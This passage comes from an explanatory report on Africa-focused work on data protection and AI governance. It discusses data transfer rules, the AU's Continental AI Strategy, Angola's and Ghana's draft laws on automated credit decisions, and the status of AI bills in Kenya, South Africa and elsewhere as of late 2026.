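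Kenya and Rwanda both belong to the EAC, whose framework has no rule on data transfers. A company that knows the Kenyan procedure therefore has to learn a different one for Rwanda, and a small company may decide that the second market is not worth the effort.

### Her proposals and national politics

King'ori wants African data protection laws to be interoperable rather than replaced by a single law. National laws would stay in place but recognise each other enough for data to move between countries. Each of her proposals responds to a strength or weakness that the AU had identified in its own framework. The central proposal is mutual recognition, which would let data flow between countries with equivalent protections without each country making separate findings. She also proposes standard contracts issued by the AU and periodic reviews of localisation rules, including their economic cost.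 Regional communities could try out shared certification schemes before the AU adopted them more widely.

The contracts look like the easiest place to start. Mutual recognition requires governments to agree on whose protections are equivalent, which is the adequacy problem again with more parties involved, while a contract only requires regulators to accept its text. But neither proposal would help the payments company in Kigali much. An AU contract could replace the one it must sign under Rwandan law, and recognition of Kenya's law could remove the need to prove safeguards. The company would still need a certificate to store the data abroad, because that rule applies however good Kenya's law is.

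Governments often have reasons for such rules that better legal drafting will not remove. In *Cross-border data flows in Africa*, a paper for the European think tank ECDPM, Musoni, Karkare and Teevan find that African states share the AU's vision of open data flows but often put national agendas first. They attribute this to security concerns, economic priorities and political ideology, citing Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique as examples. Kenya's power to keep data in the country for revenue reasons fits this pattern, since a model contract would not help a finance ministry that wants tax records within reach.

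King'ori names sovereignty and national security as reasons for the differences between countries, and suggests that governments find narrower ways to protect their interests. She says little about why a government would agree to do so. By her account, ECOWAS struggled to enforce even a binding act, which gives reason to doubt that governments would agree. ECOWAS and SADC are now revising their regional frameworks and the EAC is preparing a new one, and King'ori wants all three to be legally binding.

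A trade agreement may have a better chance. In February 2024, AU leaders adopted a Protocol on Digital Trade as part of the African Continental Free Trade Area. The protocol generally allows data to flow, and a later annex covers cross-border transfers. Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* counts the protocol and the Malabo Convention as the first sources of binding minimum standards for data protection across the continent. King'ori would use both as the baseline for her proposals. Under a trade treaty, a government that blocks data has to answer to its trading partners, who may care more about lost business than about a neglected model law. This will only help in the countries that ratify the treaty.

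## What has she written about regulating AI in Africa?

King'ori's main works on AI are a 2024 post about the African Union's AI strategy and a later analysis of legal reforms in seven countries. Both start from African governments' existing data protection laws, and the analysis also gives reasons to doubt that those laws are enough.

### The AU's Continental AI Strategy

The AU's Executive Council, on which all 55 member states sit, approved the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. King'ori wrote about it with Chuma Akana, a former summer fellow at FPF. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, describe five activities through which the AU wants its members to govern AI:

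1. Governments apply the laws they have on data protection, cybersecurity and consumer protection, and amend them where AI creates new risks.
2. They look for gaps. The AU suggests reviewing labour protections, the standards for buying AI systems, approvals in healthcare and the law on algorithmic discrimination.
3. They write national AI strategies after consulting companies, academics and the public.
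4. They set up independent reviews of AI systems, using tools such as UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment.
5. African researchers keep studying new risks and testing whether the rules work.

The AU also wants each country to have an independent body that oversees AI systems and offers redress to people harmed by them. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that plan large new AI systems.

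The timetable runs to 2030. Governments were to spend 2025 and 2026 setting up governance bodies, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and work on the main projects begins in 2028. Governments have found it easier to write strategies than to raise money. Kenya estimated that its strategy would cost 152 billion shillings over five years, but Paul Kimumwe, in *Rethinking Africa's Approach to the Politics of AI Governance and Regulation*, found no dedicated allocation for it in the 2026/27 budget.

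Nearly all of this is the AU's position, which Akana and King'ori summarise. They give their own view at the end of the post, warning that countries still differ in their privacy procedures, security safeguards and transparency rules, and that AI governance could become just as fragmented. They therefore want AI frameworks to "integrate and harmonize data protection principles" along with other ethical considerations.

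The practical argument for this is that most African countries have at least some of the relevant laws, some of which already restrict automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But AI rules built on data protection law will also inherit its weaknesses, including the limited reach of the Malabo Convention. Akana and King'ori acknowledge that regulators had taken few actions specific to AI.

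Akana and King'ori say less about a conflict within the strategy. The AU wants African developers to have far more local data, through regional data pools and easier transfers between countries, but it also wants stronger protection for personal data. If several countries pooled hospital records to train a diagnostic model, the model might work better for African patients, but those patients gave their details to a local clinic for treatment. Akana and King'ori refer readers to the AU Data Policy Framework for how to balance the two aims, but don't say which should give way in a case like this.

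Data protection rights also depend on people knowing about them, because regulators often act on complaints. *Is Africa Ready for AI?* (2026) reviewed the national AI strategies or policies of Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda, Senegal and Benin and found that none covered raising public awareness of information privacy. By contrast, the AU's strategy calls for public education about how AI works and how organisations use people's data.

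### Why seven countries are changing their laws

The second piece, *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), covers Nigeria, Kenya, Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Botswana and Seychelles. FPF lists it among King'ori's posts, and TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026) dates it to March 2026. It is unclear whether she had co-authors, so its views are best credited to FPF.

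TechCabal, citing FPF's analysts, presents the reforms as a "backdoor" way of regulating AI and the defining feature of a second wave of African digital policy. The analysis itself does not use the word, and the reasons it gives for the reforms are more varied:

- In Nigeria, one bill would make social media companies open offices in the country. Another would make app developers register with the regulator and carry out a data protection impact assessment every year.
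- In Kenya, much of the pressure came from a parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin, a project that scanned Kenyans' irises. One proposal would make foreign companies prove they have registered locally before they can register as data controllers.
- Mauritius wants the EU to recognise its law as adequate, which would help its outsourcing industry.
- Botswana replaced a 2018 law that left the regulator's independence and powers unclear. Seychelles replaced a 2002 law that it had never implemented.

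FPF found that AI was the main reason for reform only in Angola, though it also mattered in Ghana, so its findings don't support describing the whole wave of reforms as a way of regulating AI. The other reforms will still affect AI companies, because their registration and risk assessment requirements apply whether or not a developer's app contains a model.

### Angola's draft and Ghana's bill

Most African data protection laws contain a general rule on automated decisions that closely follows Article 22 of the EU's GDPR. Angola's data protection agency opened a consultation in March 2025 on revising the country's 2011 law. The Angolan draft goes much further than the general rule, with a section on AI and a separate article on credit scoring. Ghana's communications ministry took a broader approach in the bill it introduced that October to replace a 2012 Act.

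| | Angola's draft | Ghana's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Specific rules for AI | Any technology that processes personal data |
| Automated decisions | A right to refuse them, with exceptions, and to demand an explanation and human involvement | Outcomes must be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight |
| Duties on organisations | Prevent discrimination, and tell users that a service uses AI if this is not obvious | Use privacy-enhancing technologies in systems that make automated decisions |
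| Control over data | Copying or scraping personal data without consent or legal authority is a crime | Personal data is the property of the person it describes |

The Angolan ban on scraping, the automated copying of data from websites, could affect AI developers more than the section on AI does. Developers often collect training data this way, and the ban applies whatever the purpose. Offenders could face prison or a fine, and the penalty doubles if they made money from it or the data was sensitive. The AU wants more African training data, but a local team that built a language model from public web pages containing people's names could break the law.

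Ghana's ownership rule is the more unusual idea. Companies and public bodies would be custodians with a duty of care, and they would never gain ownership of the data by using it. FPF expects significant consequences for AI development and the reuse of data but does not work them out, which is hard to do. A text message between two people describes both of them, so it is unclear which of them owns it. It is also unclear what an owner could demand once a company has trained a model on her records, because nobody can simply hand the data back. Owners can also usually sell their property, and a poor borrower might sell her data for very little.

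The bill is also tougher on companies than on the security services. The 2012 Act requires the state to have a minister's certificate to use the national security exemption. The bill would give citizens ownership of their data but drop that requirement, which would remove one check on security agencies seeking the data.

### A refused loan in Angola

The Angolan draft covers credit scoring, the subject of King'ori's student article on microfinance, in the most detail. For example, a market trader in Luanda might apply for a loan through an app, and an AI system might refuse her after processing her credit report and payment history.

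Under draft Article 23, the lender needed the applicant's consent to process her credit data. It must explain the algorithm and the criteria it used. If it refused her because of a credit report, it must tell her so, identify the source and let her see the report. Seeing the report may be her most useful right, because it might list a debt she has already repaid. The article also gives her a right not to face a fully automated evaluation that could profile her negatively.

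Draft Article 33 lets a loan applicant refuse to be bound by an automated decision that has legal effects. It also covers "semi-automated" decisions, so the lender could not avoid it by having a clerk click to confirm each score. But the right does not apply if the decision was necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consented to it, and a lender would probably rely on both exceptions. It would then have to give her clear information about the criteria and procedure but would not have to reveal its trade secrets, so she might learn that her income counted against her without learning how much.

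It is also unclear whether a refusal has legal effects, since it leaves her legal position unchanged. TechCabal describes the right as also covering decisions with significant effects, which would settle the question in her favour.

Draft Article 37 would also let her ask how the system works and why it refused her, challenge the result and demand that a person take part in the decision. FPF mentions no exceptions to these rights. If there are none, she could get a human review under Article 37 even where Article 33 no longer helps her. None of the three articles entitles her to the loan, and the reviewer could look at the same score and refuse her again.

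Individual rights also do little to expose bias. Article 37 provides for fair and equal treatment, but the trader sees only her own case, and a single refusal would not reveal a pattern. TechCabal cites a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that found bias against women-led small businesses. At one Nigerian lender, women's approval rate was 23 percent lower than men's, although women had the better repayment record. Other articles in the Angolan draft ban discriminatory profiling and require organisations to prevent it, but a regulator would have to compare thousands of decisions to enforce them.

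### What regulators have done, and what they cannot do

African regulators have already applied existing law to AI in a few cases. Senegal's data protection authority rejected an application to record workplace attendance with facial recognition and told the organisation to find a less intrusive method. Mauritius's authority published a guide on health data and AI. Akana and King'ori also mention action against facial recognition in Morocco.

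The Senegalese case shows where data protection law works well. The regulator only had to ask whether the employer needed to scan faces to record attendance, which it could do without examining the software. A lending model is much harder to judge, because the lender does need to estimate who will repay, and any fault may lie in the statistics.

FPF recognises this limit. It notes that some national AI strategies express doubt that rules on automated decisions are enough to address AI's harms, and South Africa's policy framework raises the possibility of a separate AI law to complement the country's data protection law.

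King'ori made a similar point herself in March 2026, telling TechCabal that current data protection laws "really don't cover all aspects of digital governance". She thought the main difficulty was regulators' capacity, since most regulators were "still quite young". On data sovereignty, she said the aim was to identify "certain forms of data that should remain within borders for legal reasons", which fits her earlier proposal that countries review their localisation rules.

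She was optimistic about the general direction, arguing that if African countries were going the wrong way, "we would be having static laws". This is a weak argument, because a law can change for the worse. Ghana's plan to drop the security certificate is also a change, and her own organisation's analysis describes it as notable at a time when governments increasingly cite the public interest to limit privacy.

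Her colleague Bianca-Ioana Marcu moderated a recorded discussion between King'ori and Ridwan Oloyede, but the Future of Privacy Forum's description of it does not include either speaker's position on AI.

### African AI law in late 2026

No African country appears to have passed a general AI law by early December 2026, and the two drafts that FPF compared do not appear to have become law either. In May, the law firm CMS still listed Angola's revision among anticipated changes. *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI* (Marfo, 2026) reports that Ghana's minister, Samuel Nartey George, said his government was still developing its bill.

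Angola has also introduced a separate AI bill, although FPF's analysis presents it as a country that chose to revise its data protection law while others, such as South Africa, proposed AI legislation. In *Review of Angola's Proposed Law on Artificial Intelligence*, Oloyede and Adaramola examine how the AI bill and the data protection draft fit together. They list Kenya among the countries that had only announced plans or begun discussions, so they probably wrote before Kenya's AI Bill came out in February 2026. If so, Angola was already pursuing both laws when FPF published its analysis. The trader in Luanda might eventually have to work out which of the two to use.

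Kenya's attempt to pass a separate AI law shows how difficult that can be. Senator Karen Nyamu's bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026 (Parliament of Kenya, *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*, 2026). It would create an AI Commissioner, sort AI systems into four levels of risk and require developers to label AI-generated content (Tech Hive Advisory, *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)*, 2026). In October a Senate committee rejected it over fears that its penalties and compliance rules would hold back local innovation (Ngugi, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, 2026). The committee recommended that the Senate wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 2026).

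Tech Hive Advisory reports that South Africa's government published a draft AI policy in the spring and then withdrew it because of AI hallucinations (false material that an AI system had made up). In November, the officials rewriting it told a parliamentary committee considering a dedicated AI Act that they had no mandate to brief its members, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026).

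Buza and Taha (2026) confirm in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* that Nigeria had no separate AI law in August. Ethiopia has also tabled a draft, according to Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026). Chad's Senate has adopted a bill that would give the data protection authority oversight of AI systems, which is closer to the approach FPF describes.

For now, data protection law is the main form of AI regulation. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has drafted two guidance notes, one on AI and one on emerging technologies, that explain how organisations can comply with the 2019 Data Protection Act. An organisation would have to register with the Commissioner before deploying any AI system that processes personal data.

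In *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI*, Kambua writes that CIPESA, the Ugandan policy group, welcomed the notes but found serious gaps. The AI note bans real-time biometric surveillance without legal authority but does not stop officials from searching stored images of faces and irises later. Its table of high-risk systems omits political and electoral uses, although Kenya holds elections in 2027. The note protects the users of AI systems but not the Kenyan workers who label data and moderate content to train them.

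CIPESA also objects to requiring organisations to assess another country's protections before sending it AI-processed data. It fears this could lead to blanket data localisation and make it harder to use cloud services abroad. It wants the rule to follow the AU's data framework and the continental trade protocol, two of the texts King'ori used as a basis for her own transfer proposals.

Another objection was that the Commissioner's register would overlap with the public register of high-risk AI models in Nyamu's bill. The Senate committee's recommendation makes that less urgent, but it also leaves more for the guidance to cover. CIPESA wants automated decisions on matters such as credit to be reviewed by someone with real authority to overturn them. A borrower refused credit in Kenya would then get a review that the Angolan draft, as FPF describes it, does not clearly provide.
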